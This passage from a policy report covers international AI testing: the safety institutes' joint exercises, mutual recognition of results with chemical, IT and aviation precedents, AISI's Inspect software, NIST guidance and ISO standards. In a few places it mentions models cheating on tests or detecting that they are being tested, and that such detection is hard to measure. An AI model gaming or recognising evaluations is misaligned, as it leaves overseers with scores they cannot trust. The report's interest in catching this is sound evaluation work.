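- **Doubts.** Testers should report how uncertain the scores are, and look for signs that the model cheated or knew it was taking a test.

These rules would have prevented or exposed several of the problems in the joint exercises. But the members still have not settled which checks a tester with little money should do first, or whether a version of a test that uses less computing power is good enough. Nobody knows how to measure whether a model has detected that it is being tested if its output doesn't mention the test. The members also disagree about how flexible report templates should be, and they have no agreed method for testing a whole AI product rather than just the model inside it.

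Some members have proposed answers, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France's institute recommends that testers with few resources start from the decision the test will inform. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

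The most important omission from the 2026 guidance is how to interpret results, which it explicitly leaves out even though the members had named this as a priority in 2024. Two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to release. Leaving out this question probably made agreement easier, since members with domestic developers have more to lose from a strict answer.

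The guidance draws heavily on American and British work. NAAIMES repeatedly refers readers to NIST's guidance and bases its advice about practice questions on an AISI method. But it also cites a testing guide from Singapore and recommends Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, alongside Britain's Inspect.

### What smaller states gain

Singapore is the best example of a small state that has gained influence through skill. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises:

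| Member | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Singapore did as much as Britain and more than the United States, despite having a small market and no leading developer. It wrote the grading guides for the language tests in both 2025 exercises, so people in Paris, Nairobi and Seoul judged answers by Singapore's rules. It has also continued without the larger states. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed up a weakness they had noticed in the July exercise by testing how agents handle private information in 12 routine tasks, such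 as preparing for a new employee's arrival.

Japan's influence came partly from its data. A Japanese research institute had written a set of questions about private and sensitive information, and Japan's team translated the questions into the other languages for the February exercise. In July, Japan only translated, checked and graded, while South Korea's role grew. South Korea ran its own experiments and found that larger models were usually safer than smaller ones, with one unexplained exception on fraud.

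Australia ran tests in both 2025 exercises. For the first, it used researchers from its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It contributed to the 2026 guidance through its own AI Safety Institute, according to the government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

In May 2026 the Australian institute signed an agreement with Britain's AISI, which describes it as a commitment to work together on good testing practice and share research findings. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States went further by also covering access to models. Australia will probably learn a lot from AISI, but better testing methods will not give it access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

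Joint testing has not solved that problem for the other small states either. The members mostly tested models that anyone could download. If Narayan was right that only Britain and the United States could test the main developers' closed models before release, then even Singapore, despite its leading role, did not have that access.

The exercises also put little pressure on developers. In February 2025 the members named Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but did not reveal which results belonged to which model. This may have kept the discussion on methods, but it meant neither company had to answer publicly for weak safeguards.

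Kenya and Canada gained less control than Singapore. For the July exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used there, so the shared test covered dangers that matter to Kenyans. But Singapore ran the tasks and set the scoring rules, and the published records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich and has strong AI researchers, so money alone cannot explain the difference, and either country may have chosen its role.

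India isn't a member of the network, although the exercises included two of its major languages, Hindi and Telugu. Singapore's institute analysed the Hindi results. In July the AI judges disagreed with people most often in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili, which is widely spoken in Kenya. The people most likely to notice such errors therefore had little control over the judges.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Smaller institutes would learn more this way than by translating and grading, and they could repeat a test when a new model comes out. But results would be harder to compare, as they were in the pilot when three experienced teams ran the same mathematics test. To reduce this problem, a lead institute could run every test once with common settings while each of the others independently repeats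 part of it. Japan and Australia did this for their languages in February 2025.

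## Accepting another country's test results: proposals and precedents

Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's test results or certificates without repeating the work. Governments already do this for chemicals, secure IT products and aircraft. For frontier AI, it would spare developers several rounds of similar tests and let a country with few testers rely on one that has many.

Recognition could also turn skill at testing into leverage. If the EU accepted AISI's results as evidence under the AI Act, a developer that wanted an easier route into the European market, which is much larger than Britain's, would have good reason to give AISI early access, even though no British law requires it.

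### From sharing results to accepting decisions

People use the word "recognition" for arrangements that require very different amounts of trust in the foreign tester.

| Arrangement | What the relying government does | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | Reads another state's findings and decides what they are worth | Exists by agreement, for example between Britain and the United States |
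| Using the same method | Runs its own test in an agreed way | Exists in part, through the Network's guidance and shared software, but nobody has to follow it |
| Accepting test data | Treats a foreign test as if its own staff had run it, then makes its own decision | No published agreement requires this |
| Accepting a decision | Allows a release because another state has approved it | Does not exist |

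Few governments currently decide whether AI models can be released, so there are few such decisions for other governments to accept. China does make them, but largely on political grounds that most other states would not want to adopt.

Rankings can make recognition of foreign test results look more advanced than it is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* measures a country's capacity for recognition partly by whether its national accreditation body, which checks laboratories and certifiers, has signed a mutual recognition arrangement under IAF or ILAC, the international accreditation networks. A country could meet that criterion without having accepted a foreign test of a frontier model.

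### Who wants recognition

Developers have the most obvious interest in countries accepting each other's test results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will not want to give each institute a different kind of access or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) suggests that countries experiment with mutual recognition agreements. The testing company Scale AI, which worked with the US institute on new evaluations, said developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world.

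OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes common standards so that yearly safety audits would be "interoperable" across jurisdictions. It would also make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models, though CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from testing delays, but it would leave any foreign government that relied on CAISI without a result.

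Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged governments at the G7 summit in June 2026 to "resist the temptation to splinter". Amodei wants an agency that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body, which Axios compares to the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led international forum, which Axios compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

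All three want the United States to set the terms. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says Altman's forum would make AI available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes eventually requiring frontier models from any country to pass the American body's tests before they are sold in the United States.

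These plans would give developers one main test, and other countries would rely on American results, but none of the three plans clearly obliges Washington to accept other countries' results in return. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and finds only one reason in Hassabis's plan, which is access to the American market. China has called for a global organisation open to every country. Brookings would accept common standards if governments and civil society helped write them and somebody could enforce them.

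The companies' wish for a single test is also in tension with some of their other advice. Anthropic (2026) wrote its framework for regulating advanced AI mainly for the American government and encouraged other countries to adapt it. Adapting it makes sense where laws differ, but every change makes it harder for one country to use another's results.

Scholars have suggested more reciprocal systems. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements under which a system certified in one region could operate in another if it met a shared baseline. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes building on IAF and ILAC, which would first have to extend their work to AI. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify whole jurisdictions. The body would assess how well each state regulates its developers, and members would refuse imports that relied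 on AI from uncertified states.

*Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper, suggests a more modest plan involving only the EU's AI Office and AISI. The two could align how they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each could recognise the other's measurements. They would still handle the most sensitive information separately. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because it needs neither a new organisation nor American leadership.

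### What Article 39 of the AI Act allows

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already lets an assessment body from outside the EU do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that a member state authorises to check certain products before sale. The EU must first have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard.

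The article would have little effect on frontier models. It is part of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices and systems that identify people by their faces. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter, under which notified bodies issue no certificates. Even for high-risk systems, many providers are allowed to assess their own products.

Article 39 also recognises the foreign assessor, not the foreign country's rules. An authorised laboratory in Toronto would have to check a product against European law, and a Canadian approval would have no legal effect in the EU by itself. AISI therefore could not use Article 39 to make the EU accept its tests of Claude or GPT. The AI Office could still use those tests as evidence, but it would not have to.

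### What the Paris Call promises

Participants at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Government.nl published the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, developers promise to support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way that fits "existing practices and arrangements". A company that now admits only British and American testers could argue that it already complies.

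The signatories went further on sharing results, agreeing to publish the findings of their evaluations, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also want common methods and see a role for the Network in making results easier to compare. The text does not oblige any government to accept another's test. Its closest commitment is a promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which would let a government recognise a foreign standard.

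Government.nl lists nine countries, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories of the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc also notes that the Call sets no shared risk limits, so, like the Network's guidance, it leaves each government to interpret the results for itself.

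### Chemicals: accepting data and keeping the decision

In the 1970s many governments began to require safety tests on new chemicals, and companies risked having to repeat the same animal studies for each country. Governments had good reason to distrust outside laboratories. That decade, American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing firms, had falsified studies, and a court convicted three of its former managers in 1983.

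The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, addressed both problems with a binding decision in 1981. Members must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory used the OECD's test guidelines and followed its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover matters such as staff, equipment and records. A 1989 decision set out how governments must inspect laboratories and audit studies. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997, and several have, including India, Brazil and Singapore. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

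Each government still decides what to do with the data. In 2004, for example, the EU decided not to approve the weedkiller atrazine, which American farmers continue to use. This has probably helped the system last, because a country can save the cost of a test without giving up control over what its people are exposed to.

Inspection is the main way of maintaining standards. National inspectors visit the laboratories, teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors, and a government that doubts a foreign study can ask for an audit. But inspectors can miss things. In 2019 former employees of LPT, a German laboratory that held a Good Laboratory Practice certificate, accused it of manipulating studies. Good records also cannot show that a study tested the right thing, and countries can take years to agree on new test guidelines.

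The Network's guidance for AI testers resembles an early version of the OECD's test guidelines. It has no equivalent of the inspections, so a government that receives a foreign result cannot be sure that the testers followed the guidance.

### IT security: recognition that became too broad

In 1998 security agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to accept each other's certificates for IT products. A wider arrangement replaced this agreement in 2000. Licensed laboratories tested the products using the Common Criteria, a shared framework for security tests, and a national body issued the certificates. The framework had seven levels of thoroughness, and members accepted certificates up to level four.

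Under the shared framework, a manufacturer could write its own list of security claims for the laboratory to check, and it chose and paid the laboratory. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson warned in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that manufacturers would look for the most lenient evaluator.

A high level could also mislead buyers, because it showed how carefully evaluators had checked a product's security claims, not how demanding those claims were. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a level four certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-behaved users and only casual attempts to break in, although hackers on the internet were a much greater danger. Evaluations were also so slow that some products were nearly out of date by the time they got a certificate.

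In 2014 the members narrowed automatic recognition. They would accept certificates up to level four only if the product met detailed requirements that governments and industry had written together for that type of product. For all other products, they would accept certificates only up to level two. The new limits applied fully from September 2017, after a three-year transition. A group of European countries continued to recognize higher levels among themselves, including the top levels for products such as smart cards, for which their experts had developed detailed common methods.

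Members had checked one another's certification bodies from early on and could refuse a certificate where national security required it. These protections helped, but they could not make two certificates comparable when the products had met different claims. AI institutes could easily repeat this mistake by agreeing to accept any "cyber evaluation" from a recognised tester. They would do better to start with one narrow test, such as a particular simulated network attack with fixed settings and a fixed computing budget.

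### Aircraft: when the trusted regulator is wrong

Aviation regulators come closest to accepting another state's decision. Under an agreement between the United States and the EU, signed in 2008 and in force since 2011, each side's regulator relies heavily on the other's work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still issues its own approval for an American aeroplane, but it concentrates on selected features and accepts the findings of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on much of the rest.

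The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA approved it the same month. The aeroplane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. A panel of regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, so EASA, in relying on the FAA, was also relying on Boeing.

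After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then reviewed the design itself. The FAA let the aeroplane fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021 and added conditions, including a ban on using the autopilot for certain precise landings. The agreement remained in force, but EASA said that it would examine American designs more closely in future.

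Europe's right to refuse another country's results protected it only because EASA had engineers who could assess the aeroplane independently. A government that closed its AI testing institute because it considered CAISI's results good enough would keep its legal right to reject them, but would have no one who could tell when it should. It would also need to know how much of CAISI's conclusion came from CAISI's own tests and how much from the developer's.

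### Would developers choose the most lenient tester?

Anderson's warning about easy evaluators is the main objection to recognition. Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in three countries, each with its own tester, and the model has a serious flaw.

| Tester | Expert time per model | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 weeks | 90% |
| Moderate | 8 weeks | 60% |
| Lenient | 2 weeks | 20% |

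Without recognition, the model has to pass all three tests. If the testers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is

$$0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.032$$

or about 3%. With recognition and no common minimum, the developer can go straight to the lenient tester, and the flaw gets through 80% of the time. Now suppose that the countries recognise only testers who find at least 60% of such flaws. The lenient tester no longer qualifies, the developer chooses the moderate one, and the chance of a miss falls to 40%. A minimum of 90% would bring it down to 10%.

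So a common minimum helps a great deal, but the developer will probably go to whichever tester only just meets it. The 3% figure is also too optimistic, because testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same things. If the weaker testers found only flaws that the strict one would also have found, three tests would be no better than the strict test alone.

Even an honest developer could choose the lenient tester, because it is also the fastest. The effect on other testers may be worse, because an institute that depends on voluntary access might shorten its tests to avoid losing models to a rival. Every country would then get weaker results.

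Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that the problem is real and that governments can reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other experts sometimes rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI institutes could similarly assign models to recognised testers at random, and could check each tester by giving it a model with deliberately planted flaws.

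Supporters of recognition reply that duplicate testing wastes scarce expert time. In the same example, suppose the three testers have 300 weeks of expert time between them in a year when developers release 15 models, all with a serious flaw. Putting one model through all three tests takes 30 weeks, so the testers can examine only ten models. They would miss about five flaws, nearly all in the five models that nobody tested. If they pooled their time and gave each model only the strict test, once, they could cover all 15 and would miss one or two flaws.

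This reply is convincing as long as the strict tester stays strict and the experts can work together. Some duplication is still worth its cost, because a second team can find a fault in the first team's set-up, as happened in the Network's first joint exercise. Having one institute test each model fully and a second occasionally repeat part of the test would catch many such faults while costing much less than full duplication.

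### Why AI is harder

An aircraft keeps its certified design until the regulator approves a change, but a developer can alter a model or its safeguards overnight. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* points out that developers now update models weekly, far more often than anyone issues certificates. A recognised result would need to identify the exact version and safeguards tested, and lapse after any important change. OpenAI's blueprint accepts that the law should set thresholds for when a later version needs another test. Somebody would also have to check that the version on sale was the one that passed, which was difficult even for AISI with GPT-5.5. If a company used different filters in different countries, a British result might not describe the product used in Japan.

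Test methods also become outdated quickly. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months at first and replacing those that have become too easy. The OECD could not work at that speed. Governments could write an agreement that names a body to choose the tests instead of listing them, but they would then be promising to accept results from tests that did not exist when they signed. Whichever country dominated that body would gain considerable influence.

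Test results are hardest for other countries to accept when they are secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers could leak sensitive information. A chemical regulator can ask for the raw data behind a foreign study, but the NSA will not show most governments how it decides that a model is dangerous. CEPA says that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did not submit a model to AISI in September, some people in Britain feared that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

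Close intelligence partners such as Britain and the United States could let each other's cleared staff watch a secret test. Kenya or Brazil would have to accept another state's judgement without seeing its data. They could limit that risk by accepting foreign results only on secret subjects such as weapons and keeping enough staff to test everything else themselves.

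## From test software to technical standards

Governments can rely on each other's test results more easily if they test in the same way, so a state that supplied the common method could gain influence without forcing anyone to use it. Testing methods spread through the software AISI gives away, the guidance CAISI publishes, and the formal standards national delegations negotiate in committees.

| | Who decides the content | Who must follow it | Example |
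|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tool | Its maintainers | Nobody, and users can change it | Inspect, AISI's test software |
| Official guideline | The agency or group that publishes it | Nobody | NIST's draft on automated tests |
| Formal standard | National standards bodies, by vote | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI |
| Legal requirement | Legislators and regulators | Everyone the law covers | The EU AI Act's duty to evaluate the most advanced models |

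A testing method gains authority as it moves down this table, but its inventor has less control over it because more people have to agree on the wording.

### What Inspect does

AISI released Inspect, the framework it uses for many of its own tests, in May 2024. UK AISI's manual, *Inspect*, describes each test as a "task" with three parts. The dataset holds the questions, with correct answers or marking instructions. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by querying it once or by running it as an agent with tools. The scorer marks the answer.

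A capture-the-flag test runs like this:

1. Inspect loads the challenge and starts a sandbox, an isolated system where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside.
2. The solver sends the model its instructions.
3. The model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. In the manual's short example it can submit up to three answers. Testers can also limit its messages, time and cost.
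4. The scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag.
5. Inspect saves a log of the whole attempt, so testers can see why the model failed or whether it cheated.

A tester can repeat the test on another company's model by changing the model's name in one command. Inspect works with over 20 model providers and with open-weight models on the tester's own computers. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

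The default settings can affect the results. In one of the manual's examples, an AI model grades the answers, and the grader is the model under test unless the tester chooses another. The manual states this clearly and shows how to change it. But a hurried tester might keep the default and get inflated scores, since AI judges were often too lenient in the Network's joint tests.

### Who uses it

The best evidence that Inspect is useful is that independent evaluators have adopted it. According to the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its own open-source testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it.

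AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect but doesn't name them. *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal on Manifund from the library's maintainers, lists CAISI among the library's users.

There is less evidence about developers. UK AISI lists Petri, an Anthropic tool that automatically generates scenarios to test a model's behaviour, among the software that works with Inspect. Anthropic's researchers evidently find Inspect useful, but the company may use other software for the tests that inform its releases.

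All these organisations could have chosen other software, so Inspect probably spread because it is good. However, Bach and Newman's theory does not cover this kind of adoption, which involves no conflict.

### What does AISI control?

AISI gave up most of its formal control over Inspect when it released the code under an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it if they keep the copyright notice (UK AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026). Inspect also runs on the tester's own systems, so AISI can't see other governments' results or cut off their access the way the United States and its allies could with the SWIFT payment network.

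AISI keeps some influence over the default settings and over which changes enter the main version. A government that disagreed could make its own version, but would then have to maintain it and keep adding later improvements. Over 240 people have contributed code, so AISI also gets free help from outside.

OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) argues that openness builds trust because independent researchers can examine Inspect's code. OpenUK campaigns for open technology, so it was likely to approve, but a government that distrusts Britain can check the code for itself. The case study also credits AISI with setting the agenda by testing for risks such as AI that improves itself. This influence is most plausible over small institutes, which may run existing tests because they lack the resources to write new ones.

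AISI now shares the work of maintaining these tools. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, was on AISI's technical staff when he announced the library of ready-made tests in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. He later founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops Inspect together with AISI. Another nonprofit maintains the library and accepts new code only from people it has approved, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. The library's maintainers asked on Manifund for $50,000 to keep going, which is less than a thousandth of AISI's yearly budget. Britain could gain a lot of goodwill by providing this money.

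Sharing control may make the software more acceptable abroad. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see it as independent of any one developer. A foreign government might likewise trust a nonprofit more than a British security institute. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that releasing Inspect "cements our position as the world leader in this space". Sharing control weakens that claim. More people use Inspect now than in 2024, but Britain has less exclusive control over it.

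### American guidance on testing

CAISI's parent body, NIST, has long written technical guidance that companies follow voluntarily. Its recent documents on evaluating and managing AI are at different stages.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft, January 2026; comments closed in March |
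| AI 800-3 | Statistical methods for benchmark results | Published February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published March 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing tests for an organisation's own needs | Draft, August 2026; comments closed in October |

The misuse draft in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) dates from when the institute was still the AI Safety Institute. The later documents focus on measurement. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* presents AI 800-3 as a way to make benchmark results more statistically valid. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found in *NIST AI 800-4* that monitoring of released systems still lacked mature methods and a common vocabulary. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for building a custom set of tests.

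AI 800-2 has the clearest link to government testing. CAISI explains in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that the draft reflects its experience of evaluating frontier models with American companies, so its access to those models helped it write advice for everyone else. The advice covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Anyone could comment on the draft, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents work.

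The Network's July 2026 guidance still cited NIST's January draft, so an American text had shaped international advice before NIST finalized it.

CAISI has also begun work on AI agents, as NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's aims: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols; and research on agents' security and identity. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST also expresses the hope of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

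The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence government purchasing and supervision. A federal agency could make voluntary guidance binding on its suppliers by writing it into a contract. Companies that wanted the government's business would then have to follow a rule that CAISI helped write.

According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has also started testing models on questions that developers can't see in advance, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

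### Who votes on a formal standard

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, run it jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for Britain and ANSI for the United States. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating members, which can vote, and 26 observers.

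Each participating member has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as America's. Some of the committee's documents on testing are "technical specifications", which are less settled than full international standards. They need the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, or 33 members if all 49 vote.

Countries can also gain influence by providing the people who organise the work. An American chairs SC 42, and ANSI runs its secretariat. BSI supplied both leaders of the joint group on testing AI, while the leader of the group on computing methods comes from China. People in these posts can steer discussions and choose what gets attention, though they can't dictate a text.

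Testing institutes have no seat of their own on the committee. ISO lists dozens of outside organisations that can see the committee's documents, including the European Commission and MLCommons, an industry-backed benchmark developer, but none of them is a testing institute. AISI's experts would normally take part through BSI, and CAISI's through ANSI. An institute therefore needs staff willing to spend years in meetings as well as staff who can test models.

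The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, also consists of national standards bodies. Approval of a European standard depends on the population of the countries in favour as well as their number. If the European Commission requests a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers.

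Britain is at a serious disadvantage because it has no vote on the European standards most likely to affect what companies must do. BSI is still a member of the European standards organisations, and British experts can help write drafts. But since a change to EU law in 2022, only standards bodies from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area can decide whether to adopt a standard that the Commission requested.

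In 2023 the Commission asked the European committee for standards on high-risk AI systems, not frontier models. Until a harmonised standard covers frontier models, developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties.

International standards work can still influence European standards indirectly. Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO and the European body CEN can develop texts together, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) reports that a special group helps SC 42 do this with JTC 21. The two committees plan to vote jointly on documents about AI in safety equipment. Those documents don't concern frontier evaluations, but a test method that Britain promoted in SC 42 could later enter a European standard the same way.

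### How far two methods have travelled

In July 2025 AISI published a protocol for experiments that try to bring out a model's best performance. Testers who try many prompts can mistake luck for ability. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. If a tester tries 20 prompts, the average score will be about 50, but the best score will typically be about 59 by chance. On new questions, the prompt with the best score would probably get about 50.

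AISI's protocol guards against this by holding some questions back for the final score. A year later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended AISI's three-way split of the questions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A tester with 100 questions might look closely at 4 to see how the model behaves, use 72 to improve the prompts, and save 24 for the final score. The Network calls these proportions a rule of thumb, since a very large set of questions would not need as large a share for practice.

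AISI's method went from a British protocol to a ten-member group's guideline in about a year, but no formal standard is known to require the split.

The Network's joint tests got closer to a formal standard. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on assessing AI systems that take in and produce text. The proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, notes that testing institutes usually combine benchmarks with red teaming. It cites the joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, a Japanese guide to red teaming, Inspect, and Singapore's own software, Moonshot.

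Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) emphasises the country's own work, including its AI Verify toolkit and its guide for testing AI applications. Both accounts can be true, because Singapore helped lead all the joint tests.

Singapore also seems to have led the committee to take up the subject sooner. SC 42's 2025 plan had assigned the number 42119-8 to a different document, on systems that continue learning after release, and scheduled that document at least five years away. By June 2026, ISO listed Singapore's version as an approved project with a draft prepared by a working group.

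The proposal keeps the institutes' general approach but leaves out detailed requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. China's domestic rules, by contrast, require at least 2,000 general questions. Leaving out numbers makes agreement easier and stops the standard from going out of date quickly, but a company could follow it and still test very little.

The proposal also covers less than AISI's work does. It names risks such as false answers, bias and leaks of private data, and it mentions misuse in general but doesn't single out weapons. It applies to text systems, not agents that carry out long hacking tasks. The tests for which developers most value AISI are therefore the furthest from becoming a formal standard.

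Related documents are moving at different speeds:

- ISO/IEC (2025) published an overview of testing AI systems in November 2025. It has 34 pages, and one shop sells it for €167.40, while Inspect is free.
- ISO/IEC (2026) has reached the final draft of a text on checking AI systems by methods such as simulation.
- The committee registered a text on red teaming in April 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. Sixteen months later, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage.

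Judging by its version numbers, Inspect had about 200 updates in its first two years. A standards committee that consults dozens of countries can't work that quickly, so testers who need a method for this month's model will probably use Inspect while they wait for the standard.

### Do institutes matter more than companies?

Kristina Fort argued in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) that institutes are well placed to shape standards because they have technical staff, government authority and a mandate to work with other countries. She suggested that they work in several groups at once, including one with China and one open to all countries, because no single forum would suit every purpose.

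In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of private international standard-setting, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli give reasons to doubt that expertise is enough to influence standards. They surveyed companies in Europe and the United States and found that influence depended heavily on how well a country's domestic standards system fitted the international one. Companies did better when their national standards body told them early about new proposals and presented a single national position abroad. By this argument, a brilliant testing institute that rarely talks to its national standards body would have less influence than an average one that talks to its own regularly.

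Companies can also set standards without a committee. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools, and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which manages shared software projects. Inspect now supports the protocol, so the British government's test software follows a format that an American developer designed. CAISI expects industry to lead on agent standards too.

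Singapore's success fits both arguments. Its institute had tested models and written grading guides, which gave it something worth proposing. It also used the committee well and hosted the April 2026 meeting, attended by more than 35 national delegations, where the proposal was discussed. Technical skill can spread a tool without this diplomatic work, as it did with Inspect. A formal standard requires both skill and diplomacy, and companies still have an advantage because they build the systems and can send many experts to the meetings.

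### Selling British assurance

Britain also hopes to make money from testing. British companies could sell AI assurance to foreign customers, which means checking AI systems and giving customers evidence about whether to trust them. Those customers would be more likely to buy the service if they already used British methods.

The official estimates are very optimistic. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that the British industry was worth just over £1 billion a year and could reach about £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government removed obstacles to growth. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, a later government roadmap put its potential at nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right interventions.

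The industry would have to grow by over 60% a year to reach £20 billion by 2030 from about £1 billion in 2024. Reaching it by 2035 would still require growth of about 30% a year, compared with less than 20% in the 2024 estimate. The £20 billion figure is best read as an ambition, since it depends on strong demand as well as government action. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also cite projections of up to $276 billion for the global market by 2030, of which Britain would need about a tenth.

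The present figure covers far more than frontier testing. Only 84 of the 524 companies DSIT counted specialised in AI assurance. A consultancy that checks a bank's lending software for bias belongs to the same industry as Apollo Research, but AISI's skill at testing dangerous models may do little to increase the consultancy's sales.

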